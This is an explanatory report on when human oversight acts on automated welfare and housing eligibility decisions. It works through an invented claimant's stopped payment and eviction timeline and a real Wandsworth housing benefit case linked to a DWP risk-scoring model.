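# Human oversight of automated welfare and housing decisions: when it begins and who is harmed before it does

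## Automated eligibility decisions and the points at which a human can step in

An automated eligibility system is software that decides, or largely decides, whether a person gets or keeps a benefit or a home. Public agencies use these systems for welfare benefits, and many landlords use them to choose tenants. The simplest compare a claimant's income with a limit, while others use thousands of past cases to estimate how likely a claim is to contain an error. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) lists lower costs, less paperwork for staff, quicker decisions and fraud prevention among the reasons agencies give for adopting them.

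An adverse decision refuses, stops, cuts or diverts a payment, or refuses a home. Some of these decisions are wrong, and agencies commonly promise that a human will be involved at some point. The timing of that involvement matters a great deal to someone who pays rent from a benefit. A caseworker who spots a mistake the day before the payment stops can prevent the loss, but three months later can only repay the money, and the tenant may already have lost the flat.

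### One claim from application to payment

Maria Keane, an invented claimant, rents a flat by the month. In October 2025 she applies online for help with the rent and enters her income, her rent and the names of everyone who lives with her. In a step called data matching, the software compares her answers with other records, such as the wages that employers have reported to the tax office. Nothing conflicts, so the software calculates an award and pays it on the second of each month.

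The matching runs again every month. In February 2026 it finds a wage for an M. Keane with Maria's date of birth. The wage belongs to Monica, her twin sister. The software flags Maria's case for staff to examine. A caseworker opens it, sees that the wage is over the limit and confirms that the award should end. The software then places a notice in Maria's online account and takes her off the payment list, so she receives no money on 2 March.

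Real systems skip or merge some of these steps. Some stop a payment as soon as two records conflict, without anyone opening the case. Others use a default stop, which ends the payment automatically when a deadline passes, no matter who caused the delay. A claimant can lose money because an office has not yet opened an envelope she posted on time.

An automated flag has consequences even though it is only a suspicion. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had one machine-learning model in live use. Since May 2022 the model has scored requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, and sent the riskiest to a caseworker. It was about three times as effective as random sampling at identifying fraud risk, but it sent too many people aged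 45 and over and too many non-UK nationals for review. The department had enough data to test only one of nine legally protected characteristics, age, so nobody knows whether disabled claimants, for example, are flagged disproportionately.

### Fixed rules, risk scores and AI tools

Maria's system runs on fixed rules written as code. If the wage exceeds the limit, the award ends, and the rule stays the same until a person edits it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studies a fuller example, a tool called Avola, in a Dutch city given a fictitious name. Avola's developer turned the welfare statutes into a chain of rules, legal experts checked the translation, and caseworkers consult the result when they decide a claim. Such a system goes wrong when its code misstates the law or its input data are wrong.

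A statistical risk score rates a case by its resemblance to past cases. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes one for SNAP, the American food benefit. The model learns from cases that auditors have already checked. It uses household size, income, housing costs and a few other facts to estimate the probability that a payment is off by more than a set amount ($56 in fiscal year 2024). Staff then review cases from the highest probability down. The score does not show where a mistake might be, and a case near the top of the list may contain none. Nevada has spent about $1 million on a system that ranks cases by risk (Blake, *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*).

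Newer AI tools read the documents themselves. In the design that Chohlas-Wood simulated, a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, compares a payslip with the figure the caseworker entered and flags any mismatch. It cannot find a job that the applicant never mentioned, because nothing in the file points to one. Michigan staff already use an AI tool to review cases line by line before the state pays benefits, according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns about past automation failures* (2026). In three months, the state used it in 17,500 reviews and found $150,000 in potential payment errors. Blake notes that officials have not disclosed how often it flags cases that contain no error, which makes it hard to judge how the tool affects the households it flags. Other states are also turning to AI, and the advocates in Axios' *States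 are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) see little evidence of safeguards.

The best-documented losses of benefits and homes mostly involve technology older than generative AI. Fixed rules cancelled jobseekers' payments in Australia, and American landlords buy statistical scores to screen applicants. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban group these systems with generative AI because failures in any of them hurt more people at once than a single clerk's mistake does, and staff have more trouble tracing and fixing the cause. Some experts prefer to treat rule-based software separately. The type of system affects how a reviewer checks a decision. A reviewer can redo a fixed rule's arithmetic by hand, but a score of 80 per cent cannot be right or wrong about one household, so the reviewer has to look into the household's circumstances from scratch.

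### Where a human can act

A human can first step in at the design stage, before the system has handled any claims. Officials and developers choose which records to match, how close a match must be, and what happens when a form is late. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want recipients and front-line staff involved at this stage and every later one, partly because recipients know at once when a record is not theirs. If anyone had shown a group of claimants a rule that matches people on initial, surname and date of birth, they would probably have pointed out that it can confuse twins who share an initial.

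Once the system is running, a human can review a case before an adverse decision takes effect. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, treats this as the moment that can matter most, because an operator can still intervene before the output does any harm (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025).

American states do something similar, called preauthorization review. After a caseworker reaches a preliminary decision on a SNAP case, an experienced colleague looks for errors before any benefits go out. States have a strong motive to do this because, from October 2027, those with a payment error rate of 6 per cent or more must pay part of the cost of benefits. That rate measures money paid wrongly to households on the programme but, as a finance writer quoted by Blake points out, leaves out eligible people who were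 turned away. A state could therefore improve its rate while eligible families go without benefits. A check before payment protects claimants from wrong refusals only if the reviewer also looks at refusals.

A human can also step in during the short period while decisions are taking effect. Someone who watches the daily totals may notice that the software has stopped five times as many payments as usual, and can halt the run before the next batch goes through. This requires a screen that displays the totals and a person with the authority to halt the run.

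In a review after effect, a human examines the case after the payment has stopped or the home has gone to someone else, and can only repair the harm. Often this happens only if the affected person asks, which makes it a challenge-triggered review. In the United States, due process generally entitles a person to notice of the decision, an explanation and a hearing before a human officer. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban report that hearing officers often defer to the software's result, or have no other basis for a decision because the software has replaced the older criteria.

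Auditors and judges are usually the last to step in. They can order an agency to change the whole system, which a hearing officer deciding a single case is unlikely to do, but by then many people may have gone months without money.

### A human decision on the wrong question

Officials tend to answer concerns about automation by saying that a person makes the final decision. In Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, a DWP spokesperson said of the Universal Credit advances model that "Real people always make the final call". Michigan's spokesperson made much the same point about food benefits. Both statements may well be accurate, but Maria's caseworker also made the final call. The caseworker checked whether the wage was over the limit, which it was, but nobody asked whose wage it was.

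De Troya and colleagues describe a hypothetical case of this kind, in which Avola recommends refusal based on an out-of-date government record. The caseworker, who has the final say, thinks of Avola as a tool that simply applies the law, sees no reason to doubt it, and refuses someone who qualifies. A legal adviser who took part in the study suggested that staff may also be short of time and may have to justify in writing any departure from the recommendation. If so, correcting a wrong result takes a caseworker more work than accepting it.

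The EDPS describes an algorithm that Poland used between 2014 and 2019 to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared tax-office income figures with what claimants had reported and generated debt notices from the differences. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many passed them through without checking them properly because their targets rewarded volume. The EDPS concludes that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the decisions are automated and plan its oversight accordingly. That seems the safer assumption, though how often reviewers catch errors is an empirical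 question.

Sometimes no human considers eligibility at all. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) examines *Holmes v. Knodell*, a federal case about SNAP in Missouri. Applicants had to complete an interview, usually by phone, but the lines were so congested that many never got through. Nearly half of all denials were procedural, meaning that the state rejected people for missing a step such as the interview, without judging whether they qualified.

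### The interval and its four parts

The interval is the time from when an adverse decision takes effect to when a human has corrected it and the money or home has been restored. It has four consecutive parts: the time until the person learns of the decision, then until they challenge it, then until a human reviews it, and then until the money or home is restored.

| Date in 2026 | What happens | Part that ends here | Days |
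|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The payment does not arrive | (the interval starts) | 0 |
| 12 March | Maria, who had assumed a bank delay, finds the notice | Learning of the decision | 10 |
| 30 March | She asks for a review | Challenging it | 18 |
| 26 May | A reviewer sees that the wage is Monica's | Waiting for a human review | 57 |
| 9 June | The missing payments reach her account | Getting the money back | 14 |
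| | | Whole interval | 99 |

Four monthly payments fail to arrive in those 99 days. Whether Maria still has a home at the end depends on her landlord and on how fast the local courts evict.

An agency that publishes its average review time would report 57 days here and omit the other 42. Halving the wait for a reviewer would still leave about 70 days. The remaining delays need other remedies, such as sending a text message on the day of the decision or paying arrears overnight. The agency is also partly responsible for the 18 days Maria takes to challenge the decision. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban describe notices so vague or contradictory that people cannot tell what they would have to prove, and hours-long calls that may never reach a human.

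If the notice had reached Maria in February and a reviewer had acted on her challenge before 2 March, there would have been no interval. Where review depends on a challenge, the interval never ends for people who do not make one, and they are left out of any average of completed reviews. The loss of a home is also hard to reverse, because an agency can repay rent but cannot easily recover a flat where another tenant now lives.

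### One person's error and a fault that affects many

Maria's reviewer deletes Monica's wage from the file and restores the award, but the matching rule stays the same. Unless somebody changes it, the next monthly match may add the same wage again, and other people who share an initial, a surname and a birthday with someone else will keep losing payments. If the rule went live in September 2025 and an auditor noticed the fault in October 2026, it would have run for 13 months, about four times as long as Maria's own interval, and some of the people affected would still be waiting for their money.

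MiDAS, Michigan's system for detecting fraud in unemployment claims, wrongly accused about 40,000 people in its first two years, according to Blake. When the state later reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings, it found no fraud in 93 per cent of them.

Individual challenges are a poor way to discover such faults. Daw and colleagues cite the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who studied American disability benefits and argued that burdensome appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's errors. The way complaints are handled can also hide the pattern. In the Dutch city, a complaint about a decision goes to the caseworker responsible for it, and de Troya and colleagues warn that the city may never compile the complaints. The city's own impact assessment gave no error rate for Avola, on the grounds that error was "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

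In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from what they call systemic oversight, in which people study results over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system. A third type, compliance oversight, enforces regulations and contracts. An agency can carefully oversee individual outputs in real time and still have nobody responsible for systemic oversight.

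The cause of a system-wide fault is sometimes easy to remove. In *Barry v. Lyon*, an earlier American case, an automated match imposed an eligibility condition that federal law did not allow, and the remedy was to remove the match. Missouri's phone lines had no such faulty rule. The state had 200 to 300 staff for all its phone and interview work and estimated that it needed more than 400 to answer calls promptly. Callers gave up, then rang again because they had no alternative, which lengthened the queue for everybody. Whether an applicant got food benefits depended partly on whether the call got through, a result Daw and colleagues describe as "emergent arbitrariness". Each denied applicant's file recorded only a missed interview, so a reviewer who took the files one at a time could have upheld every denial.

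## How a stopped payment becomes a lost home, and who has the least time

A landlord can start an eviction once the tenant owes enough rent, and does not have to wait for a benefits agency to review whether it stopped the right person's payment. A claimant can therefore lose her home before she wins her case.

### Eviction for rent arrears in England

On 1 May 2026, the Renters' Rights Act 2025 abolished "no-fault" evictions for private tenants in England, so a landlord must now prove one of a list of legal reasons, called grounds for possession. The strongest ground for unpaid rent is ground 8, which applies to tenants who owe at least three months' rent, or 13 weeks' rent if they pay weekly or fortnightly. The landlord must give four weeks' notice before applying to court. Previously, two months' arrears and two weeks' notice were enough, according to the government's *Guide to the Renters’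 Rights Act* (2025).

The tenant must owe that much on the day the landlord serves notice and again on the day of the hearing. If she does, the judge must order her to leave. The housing charity Shelter's guide *What the Renters' Rights Act means for rent arrears evictions* (2026) calls ground 8 a "blunt tool" because the judge cannot consider why the rent went unpaid or whether the tenant is willing to repay it. Her defences are mostly technical, such as a mistake in the landlord's notice. Courts must now ignore some arrears caused by late Universal Credit payments, but that may not help a claimant whom the agency has wrongly found ineligible.

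Landlords can also go to court over smaller arrears or persistent late payment. In these cases the judge can decide whether to order an eviction and, according to the government's guide *Private renting*, may let the tenant stay on condition that she clears the debt in instalments.

### Maria's case, month by month

Maria Keane, the invented claimant whose payment stopped because of her twin sister's wage, received the missed money after 99 days. Suppose she lives in England, has no savings, and relied on the benefit for all of her £1,000 rent, due on the third of each month. She misses her first rent payment on 3 March and her third on 3 May, which brings her to the ground 8 threshold. Her landlord serves notice on 5 May and applies to court on 3 June. Maria receives the back payment on 9 June, about seven weeks before a hearing is likely. If she pays it to her landlord at once, the judge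 cannot evict her under ground 8.

She was lucky that her reviewer noticed whose wage it was. Suppose instead that the reviewer upholds the decision on 26 May, and two weeks later Maria appeals to the independent tribunal for benefit cases. Appeals that this tribunal closed between April and June 2026 took an average of 37 weeks, according to the official *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). Property Industry Eye's *Landlord possession claims rise 6% as repossessions fall* reports the Ministry of Justice's median eviction times for the same three months. Measured from the landlord's claim, these were 7.6 weeks to a court order, 14.9 weeks to a warrant, which authorises bailiffs to act, and 27.1 weeks to repossession. The table applies these times to Maria.

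| Date | Eviction | Benefit challenge | Rent owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2026 | Maria misses her first rent payment | | £1,000 |
| 30 March | | She asks for a review | £1,000 |
| 3 May | She misses her third payment and reaches the threshold | | £3,000 |
| 5 May | The landlord serves four weeks' notice | | £3,000 |
| 26 May | | The reviewer upholds the decision | £3,000 |
| 3 June | The landlord applies to court | | £4,000 |
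| 9 June | | She appeals to the tribunal | £4,000 |
| 27 July | The judge orders her to leave | | £5,000 |
| 15 September | The court issues a warrant | | £7,000 |
| 10 December | Bailiffs repossess the flat | | £10,000 |
| 23 February 2027 | | The tribunal finds that the wage was her sister's | |

The bailiffs come 75 days before the tribunal's ruling, and Maria may well have left before they arrive. A judge who orders possession on a mandatory ground usually gives the tenant 14 days to leave, or up to 42 in cases of exceptional hardship, according to Shelter's *Assured tenancy mandatory grounds from 1 May 2026*. If Maria obeyed the order, she would be out by 10 August, more than six months before the ruling.

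The exact dates make this comparison look more precise than it is. The tribunal's figure is a mean for all the benefits it deals with, while the court figures are medians for all landlord claims, many of which began under the old law. For waits like these, the mean is usually longer than the median. Cornerstone Barristers' *Grounds for possession under the Renters’ Rights Act 2025* cites an average of 33.8 weeks from claim to possession in April to June 2025, when the average appeal took 34 weeks. On that basis, the two procedures take about the same time, and Maria's bailiffs would arrive in late January, still a month before her ruling.

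In parts of the country the bailiffs would arrive later. The trade site LandlordZONE reports London cases in which landlords waited seven or eight months after applying for a bailiff appointment. Maria might then win her appeal while still living in the flat, but winning would probably not prevent her eviction. A court cannot delay the warrant in a ground 8 case, according to Shelter's *Renters' Rights Act for debt advisers*, so the deadline that matters for someone in her position is the hearing, and after it she would depend on the landlord's goodwill.

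The average benefit appeal took 18 weeks in early 2013 and 35 in early 2026, according to *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* from the Institute for Fiscal Studies. At the 2013 speed, Maria would have had her ruling on 13 October, before the bailiffs but well after the hearing. The wait will probably get longer. Between April and June 2026 the tribunal received 46,000 appeals and closed 31,000, leaving about 129,000 open at the end of June, roughly a year's work at that rate.

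Landlords also complain about delay, with some reason. They are owed nearly £9,000 on average by the time an arrears case reaches a hearing, and the debt typically doubles during the legal process, according to research reported in *Rent arrears reach £9,000 as court delays double landlord losses* (Loc, 2026). Maria's landlord did nothing wrong and is still £5,000 short in July. *Eviction cases rise 21% following Renters' Rights Act* (Loc, 2026) reports that eviction cases have risen 21 per cent since the Act came in, and the Law Society, which represents solicitors, wants more money for the courts to clear the backlog. But if possession hearings speed up and benefit appeals do not, tenants whose benefit stopped by mistake will have less time to get it back.

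### Homes that people can lose sooner

Most housing association tenants are still on the old version of ground 8, because the government does not plan to extend the reform to social housing until 2027. If Maria rented from a housing association that used this ground, she would reach the threshold on 3 April, when she missed her second payment. Her landlord could serve two weeks' notice on 7 April and apply to court on 22 April. At the median speed, the hearing would fall around 14 June, five days after her back payment would arrive if the reviewer spotted the mistake. If the payment were slightly later and missed the hearing, she would lose her home. The Court of Appeal held in *North British Housing v Matthews* that a court cannot adjourn a ground 8 case under the old rules to await a benefit payment, even one that is only days away.

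People in temporary accommodation can have much less protection than that. An English council must house an applicant while it investigates her case if it has reason to believe she may be homeless, eligible for help and in priority need. Shelter's *Local authority interim duty to accommodate* explains that people housed at this stage are generally "excluded occupiers", a category that also covers lodgers who share a home with their landlord and asylum seekers in Home Office accommodation. Once their right to stay has ended, a landlord can evict them without a court order. The Supreme Court decided, in a judgment by Lord Hodge (2014), that councils do not need one to evict people from this kind of accommodation.

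The law sets no fixed notice period for excluded occupiers. According to the government's guide *Private renting evictions*, the landlord need only give "reasonable notice", which does not have to be in writing and depends on factors such as how long the person has lived there and how often they pay rent. When the notice ends, the landlord can change the locks. The landlord does not have to wait for arrears to reach a set level, and the family gets no hearing at which to explain that the agency made a mistake.

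Councils can choose to delay action on unpaid rent. In one case involving Lambeth council, in south London, an applicant could not claim housing benefit straight away because they had no national insurance number. The council undertook not to act on the arrears while the claim was pending, and the court accepted the accommodation as suitable. A council that evicts an applicant must keep investigating their homelessness case.

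A household's position often improves once the council accepts a long-term duty to house it, though how much depends on the facts. Some households become tenants of a private landlord who has an arrangement with the council. The Act gives these landlords a separate ground for eviction, with four weeks' notice, when the council no longer needs the property for that household. They can use it even if the tenant owes no rent.

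### Why back payment does not restore the home

The tribunal can order the agency to pay Maria everything it owes her, but it has no power over the flat, which may have a new tenant by February. Maria may also have to pay the landlord's legal costs, which her back payment isn't meant to cover. Back payments can also take far longer than Maria's. A mother in Wandsworth, in south London, waited three years for hers.

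An eviction can also count against Maria when she asks the council for help. Councils owe less to people who have made themselves homeless on purpose, and Shelter's guide for debt advisers warns that a council might put someone with a possession order for arrears in that category. Maria could reasonably answer that she stopped paying only because the agency stopped paying her. But in August the official record still lists her as ineligible, so she would have to persuade a housing officer that another public body had made a mistake.

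The best evidence on what happens to people after an eviction comes from the United States, where landlords file eviction cases against more than two million households a year. The effect of the eviction itself is hard to isolate because people who end up in housing court tend to have other troubles already, such as a lost job or an illness, and would have done badly in the following year anyway. *Eviction and Poverty in American Cities* (Collinson, Humphries and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by linking court files from New York City and Cook County, which includes Chicago, to other official records and comparing tenants whose cases went to different judges. Some judges order evictions more readily than others, and the courts assign cases to them more or less at random. Similar tenants therefore faced different chances of eviction, and later differences between them can be attributed to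 the court's decision.

Collinson and colleagues found that an eviction order increased homelessness and hospital visits over the next two years, and reduced earnings, spending on durable goods and access to credit. The effects on housing and work fell mainly on women and Black tenants. In the longer run, evicted tenants had more debt and lower credit scores. An agency that repays six months of rent does not replace lost wages or repair a damaged credit record, and a poor credit score can lead the next landlord to reject the tenant.

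The study covers tenants evicted for many different reasons, and very few can have been victims of a benefit error. But there is no obvious reason why losing a home should do less damage when the arrears were someone else's fault. The effects could well differ in size in England, where health care is free and councils have duties to some homeless people.

### Who has the least time

Savings delay every date on the landlord's side of the table. Each £1,000 in Maria's savings would pay one month's rent and move the hearing back by about a month. She would need seven or eight months' rent saved for the tribunal to rule and the money to arrive before the hearing. People who claim help with their rent seldom have that much, and the dates in the table apply to those with no savings.

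Slow post has the opposite effect because it delays the challenge but not the landlord's dates. Maria found her notice ten days after the payment stopped. If the agency had written to an old address and she had only learned the reason on 12 May, the same helpful reviewer would have restored her money on 9 August, nearly two weeks after the hearing. She could then lose her home because of a misdirected letter, even if the agency admitted its mistake when she first challenged it. People who move often, including those in temporary accommodation, are more exposed to this.

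Disabled people make up a large share of those waiting. Personal Independence Payment (PIP), which helps disabled people with extra costs, accounted for 59 per cent of the appeals the tribunal received between April and June 2026. A household that loses PIP may have to choose between the rent and those extra costs, even though PIP is not a rent benefit. Two-thirds of the PIP claimants whose appeals reached a hearing won.

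The court process is hard for anyone who struggles with English, paperwork or computers. A tenant has 14 days to return the defence form, according to the government's guide *Notices of possession served from 1 May 2026*. If she wants to bring a claim against the landlord, she can send it by post, or in a single email of under 10MB and no more than 25 printed pages. The court will accept a short statement from someone who finds the form too difficult, and she can get free legal advice from the day she receives a written notice. These measures help a tenant who opens the letter, understands it and knows who to ring. It is harder to say how many tenants do not, because the figures contain little about people who miss these steps.

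### What appeals can and cannot reveal about errors

The tribunal decided 20,000 benefit appeals at a hearing between April and June 2026, and claimants won 60 per cent of them. In Universal Credit appeals, they won 45 per cent. These figures do not show what share of all adverse decisions are wrong, because they cover only people who appealed and whose cases reached a hearing, and leave out anyone who gave up after the first letter.

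Suppose an agency stops 1,000 claims, 50 claimants get to a hearing and 30 of them win. The other 950 decisions are never tested. The 60 per cent success rate at hearings is compatible with an overall error rate anywhere from 3 per cent, if all the untested decisions were right, to 98 per cent, if they were all wrong.

People who do not appeal may have weaker cases on average. Some know that the agency was right, and others decide, perhaps on advice, that a doubtful claim is not worth a 37-week wait. Claimants who do appeal may also win because they brought new evidence to the tribunal, rather than because the original decision was careless.

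Many people fail to appeal for reasons unrelated to the strength of their case. They may be ill or busy looking for somewhere to live, or they may never have received the letter. Some cannot tell that there was a mistake. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who successfully sued Arkansas over an algorithm that cut disabled people's home care, told Axios that for more than a year and a half nobody on the state's staff could explain how it worked. A resident who lost hours of care in that period would have struggled to say what was wrong with the calculation. Such errors could be as common among people who don't appeal as among those who do, or more common.

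Changes in the number of appeals are also a poor measure of how often decisions are wrong. The IFS attributes much of the growth in demand for tribunals to more people applying for the underlying rights and benefits, so appeals can rise while the share of wrong decisions stays the same. Appeals can also fall because a new online form puts people off.

To find the real error rate, an agency has to recheck a random sample of its adverse decisions, including those nobody challenged. Michigan came closer to this than most when it reviewed thousands of MiDAS fraud findings.

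## A London mother's housing benefit, stopped in 2021 and repaid three years later

In July 2021 Wandsworth Council stopped paying housing benefit to Maya, the name given to a mother of three in The Independent's *Council threatens to evict woman after wrongly axing housing benefit*. Housing benefit helps people pay their rent, and councils run it. Universal Credit has replaced it for most tenants of working age, but it still covers rent in temporary accommodation like Maya's. The council had provided that accommodation, so it was demanding rent from her after stopping her benefit. Over three years her arrears grew to about £20,000, and the council took her to court to evict her.

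### From the stop to the back payment

Wandsworth council asked Maya for proof of income and more than a year's worth of Universal Credit calculations, and ended her housing benefit when she did not supply them. Her barrister, Jeremy Ogilvie-Harris, argued that the council had no right to ask. According to Cornerstone Barristers' *Local authority agrees to pay £19k in housing benefit* (2024), people on Universal Credit automatically qualify for full housing benefit, and Maya had already shown that she was on Universal Credit. A council may not reopen the DWP's assessment without strong and clear evidence of fraud, which Wandsworth did not have.

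Maya then received eviction notices, two of them while her young child was in intensive care. She told The Independent that her hair fell out and that she became too anxious to open letters. This put her at a serious disadvantage because the dispute was about unanswered post.

By the time her lawyers took the case, she could no longer bring an ordinary appeal. She could only ask the council to correct an "official error" and, if it refused, apply for judicial review, in which a High Court judge decides whether a public body has acted lawfully. Her lawyers, funded by legal aid, sent the council a draft of the claim. Within two days, the council conceded that it had acted unlawfully. It paid her £19,281.06, at least £700 less than the arrears. Press reports describe an attempt to evict her but don't mention whether she had to leave.

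Nobody has published the date of Maya's first complaint, so it is unclear how much of the three years she spent waiting for a reply. But the argument that succeeded relied on her Universal Credit award, which the council already had proof of, so an officer who knew the rule could have settled the matter in 2021.

Because Maya's landlord was a public body, she could have used the unlawful benefit decision as a defence in the eviction case, an advantage she had over private tenants. Ogilvie-Harris recommends this defence to others in temporary accommodation, where he says such disputes are common. The defence still requires a lawyer, or a tenant who knows that the council had no right to the documents.

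### How a risk score can end in a stopped payment

Maya's lawyers think government software probably prompted the council's request. The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative is a DWP programme that pays councils to recheck claims. Every month, each council sends the department a record of its live claims. A statistical model estimates how likely each claimant is to have had a change of circumstances that the council does not know about, such as a new job or a partner moving in. The department then returns the claims to the council in a file, ranked from highest score to lowest, and flags the 400,000 highest-scoring claims in the country.

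Councils that take part carry out a "full case review" of their share. An officer goes through the evidence on the claim, looks for anything more recent, and recalculates the award. DWP's *A6/2021* (2021), a circular to councils, set out the rules in force when Maya's payment stopped. The department paid £21.43 a review, enough for 57 minutes of staff time, and told councils to use its score instead of their own risk indicators. If an officer had reviewed a flagged claim within the past year, the council could skip it and take the claim with the next highest score.

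The claimant first hears about this in a letter. *Inside the UK's Poverty Panopticon*, an investigation by the British civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, reports that the letter demands many documents, usually within one month. If they do not arrive in time, the council suspends the benefit by default and can later cancel it.

DWP's guidance allows councils to count such a stop as a successful review. The review qualifies if the claimant does not provide the information and the council suspends and then terminates the claim, according to DWP's answers to councils' questions in *Appendix A*. The council records the outcome as a decrease in benefit, under the same code it uses when an officer discovers an overpayment.

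### Did the score lead to Maya's review?

The headline of the newspaper's print version, Croft's *Woman faced eviction after defective DWP algorithm* (2024), links the threatened eviction to the software. Ogilvie-Harris, however, only "suspected" that the initiative had affected his client, and the DWP told the paper that it lacked the information to verify whether the model had profiled her. In a statement printed by Smulian, a reporter for the trade site Local Government Lawyer, the council blamed an "administrative error" and did not mention software.

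Some of the department's own documents support the lawyers. Wandsworth opted in for 2020–21 and received £53,486.63, according to DWP's *S8/2020 Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative funding* (2020). The model also tends to score people in temporary accommodation higher than the average claimant.

Other documents, however, suggest that Wandsworth was not being paid to review flagged claims in the month when it stopped Maya's benefit. Participation was optional in 2021–22, and Wandsworth is not on any of the three lists the department published of councils it paid that year, which cover those that started in April (DWP's *S8/2021(revised): Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative funding* (2021)), July (DWP's *S9/2021* (2021)) and October (DWP's *S11/2021* (2021)).

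The score may still have played a part. All councils received the monthly file, whether or not they took part in the scheme, so Wandsworth could have used it after leaving. It could also have begun Maya's review in March 2021, while it was still in the scheme, and ended her award in July after a letter, a deadline and a suspension. But councils also recheck claims for other reasons, and an officer may have picked hers without looking at the score.

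The council could probably settle the question by checking Maya's file. The department told councils to enter a particular code whenever a review began with a high risk score. If Wandsworth's staff followed that instruction, the code on Maya's claim would show whether her review began that way. Until someone publishes that code, the lawyers' theory is plausible but unproven.

### What the pilot and the later figures count

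The department justified the initiative with a pilot that 16 councils ran in 2019. DWP's *A9/2020* (2020) reports that 64 per cent of reviews of high-risk claims led to a change in entitlement, compared with 22 per cent for medium-risk claims. After three years of normal use, only about one in three people reviewed were being paid the wrong amount, according to data obtained from the department and reported in Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024).

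The 64 per cent counted as "wrong" includes any change in entitlement, up or down, and councils have a separate code for reviews that find a claimant was getting too little. Big Brother Watch says the pilot found overpayments in 68 per cent of high-risk claims, but this does not match the department's circulars. The headline rates do not show how many changes were in the claimant's favour.

They may also include people whose payments were right all along. The table applies the department's recording rules to five possible outcomes.

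| What happens during the review | How the council records it | Does it count as a change? |
|---|---|---|
| The officer finds that the claimant gets too little | Benefit increased | Yes |
| The officer finds that the claimant gets too much | Benefit decreased | Yes |
| The claimant does not reply and the council ends the claim | Benefit decreased | Yes |
| The claimant happens to report a new job that cuts the award | Benefit decreased | Yes |
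| The officer finds nothing wrong | No change | No |

The fourth row is there because the guidance assumes that a review caused any change that arrived while it was open. The third row describes what happened to Maya. If the council reviewed her claim under the initiative, its records would show a successful review, and the model would be credited with selecting her, even though she was owed the full amount.

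The figure of 200,000 people reviewed without cause is the number above what the pilot had led the department to expect. Big Brother Watch says that over three years councils reviewed almost 380,000 people who were getting the right amount. With 34 per cent of reviews leading to a change, 380,000 unchanged claims imply about 576,000 reviews in total. If the rate had been 68 per cent, about 184,000 people would have been reviewed for nothing, so the excess is about 196,000. Using the department's 64 per cent, the excess is about 173,000.

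The group estimated that £4.4 million went on pointless checks. This seems to cover only the excess, since £4.4 million would pay for about 205,000 reviews at £21.43 each. All 380,000 reviews would have cost roughly £8.1 million. Neither sum includes the time claimants spent gathering documents or the rent they missed if the council suspended their benefit.

It is hard to say how bad a success rate of one in three is. It is higher than the pilot's rate for medium-risk claims, and repeated reviews may have left fewer errors to find. A comparison with randomly chosen claims would show how much the model adds. The department can also fairly point out that finding an error early leaves the claimant with a smaller debt, and the average overpayment in the pilot was £1,362. A claimant who sends in the documents and keeps the same award loses an afternoon or two. The serious harm falls on people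 who do not reply in time, and neither success rate shows how many there are.

### "It is for the local authority"

The DWP told The Independent that the initiative is a tool to help councils keep claims correct, and that councils carry out the reviews and decide what people are entitled to. The department is right about who made the decision. The unlawful request for a year of Universal Credit calculations was Wandsworth's mistake, whatever led an officer to open the file. The score did not require the request, and the department left councils to decide how to conduct a review.

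The defence is less convincing about who influenced the decision. DWP chose the claims and paid for each review. Councils had some choice over which claims to review but much less over how many. DWP monitored the number and told councils it would contact any that did fewer reviews than it had funded.

It also gave each council a performance score, the Award Accuracy Indicator, which divides the value of the benefit reductions a council achieves by the value the department expected. Terminated claims count as reductions, but increases are not counted. The department says it leaves them out because unreported reductions are far larger than unreported increases, and including both would make the measure complicated. Ending Maya's award would therefore have improved Wandsworth's score, even if the initiative had nothing to do with her review. The score would not have improved if an officer had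 noticed that she was on Universal Credit and closed the file.

None of this proves that the incentives affected the officer who handled her claim. If Wandsworth had left the scheme by then, it had no review target that year. The department's defence would then be stronger in her case than in cases from councils that were taking part, which had several hundred letters to send and funding for an hour's work on each claim.

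The division of work also made the mistake harder to catch. The department had assessed Maya's income for Universal Credit and the council provided her home, so between them they already knew most of what a review needed to establish. Councils had told the department that many of their flagged claims came from people on Universal Credit, mainly in supported accommodation, which is housing that comes with care or support. In response, the department gave councils more freedom to skip supported accommodation claims. A rule that no council may stop a Universal Credit claimant's housing benefit over missing proof of income would have protected Maya, no matter how her review began.

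### The initiative now, and an AI test in Universal Credit

Someone in Maya's position is less likely to face one of these reviews today. DWP's circular *A2/2026* (2026) says the department is paying councils in 2026–27 to review pension-age claims in which the council itself assesses the claimant's income. Councils no longer have to follow the order of the scores. The model still rates temporary accommodation as higher risk, but the circular says councils should not need to default to those claims. The department also pays councils an extra £2.68 per review to tell claimants the outcome, even when nothing has changed.

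Housing benefit can still be stopped by default when a claimant does not respond. Test Valley Borough Council's *The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy* says that selecting a pensioner's claim for review does not mean the council suspects them of anything. It also says the claim "will be suspended" if they do not complete the review within a month. Choosing every claim in a category avoids singling people out by score, but a pensioner who is in hospital when the letter comes could still miss the deadline and have their benefit suspended.

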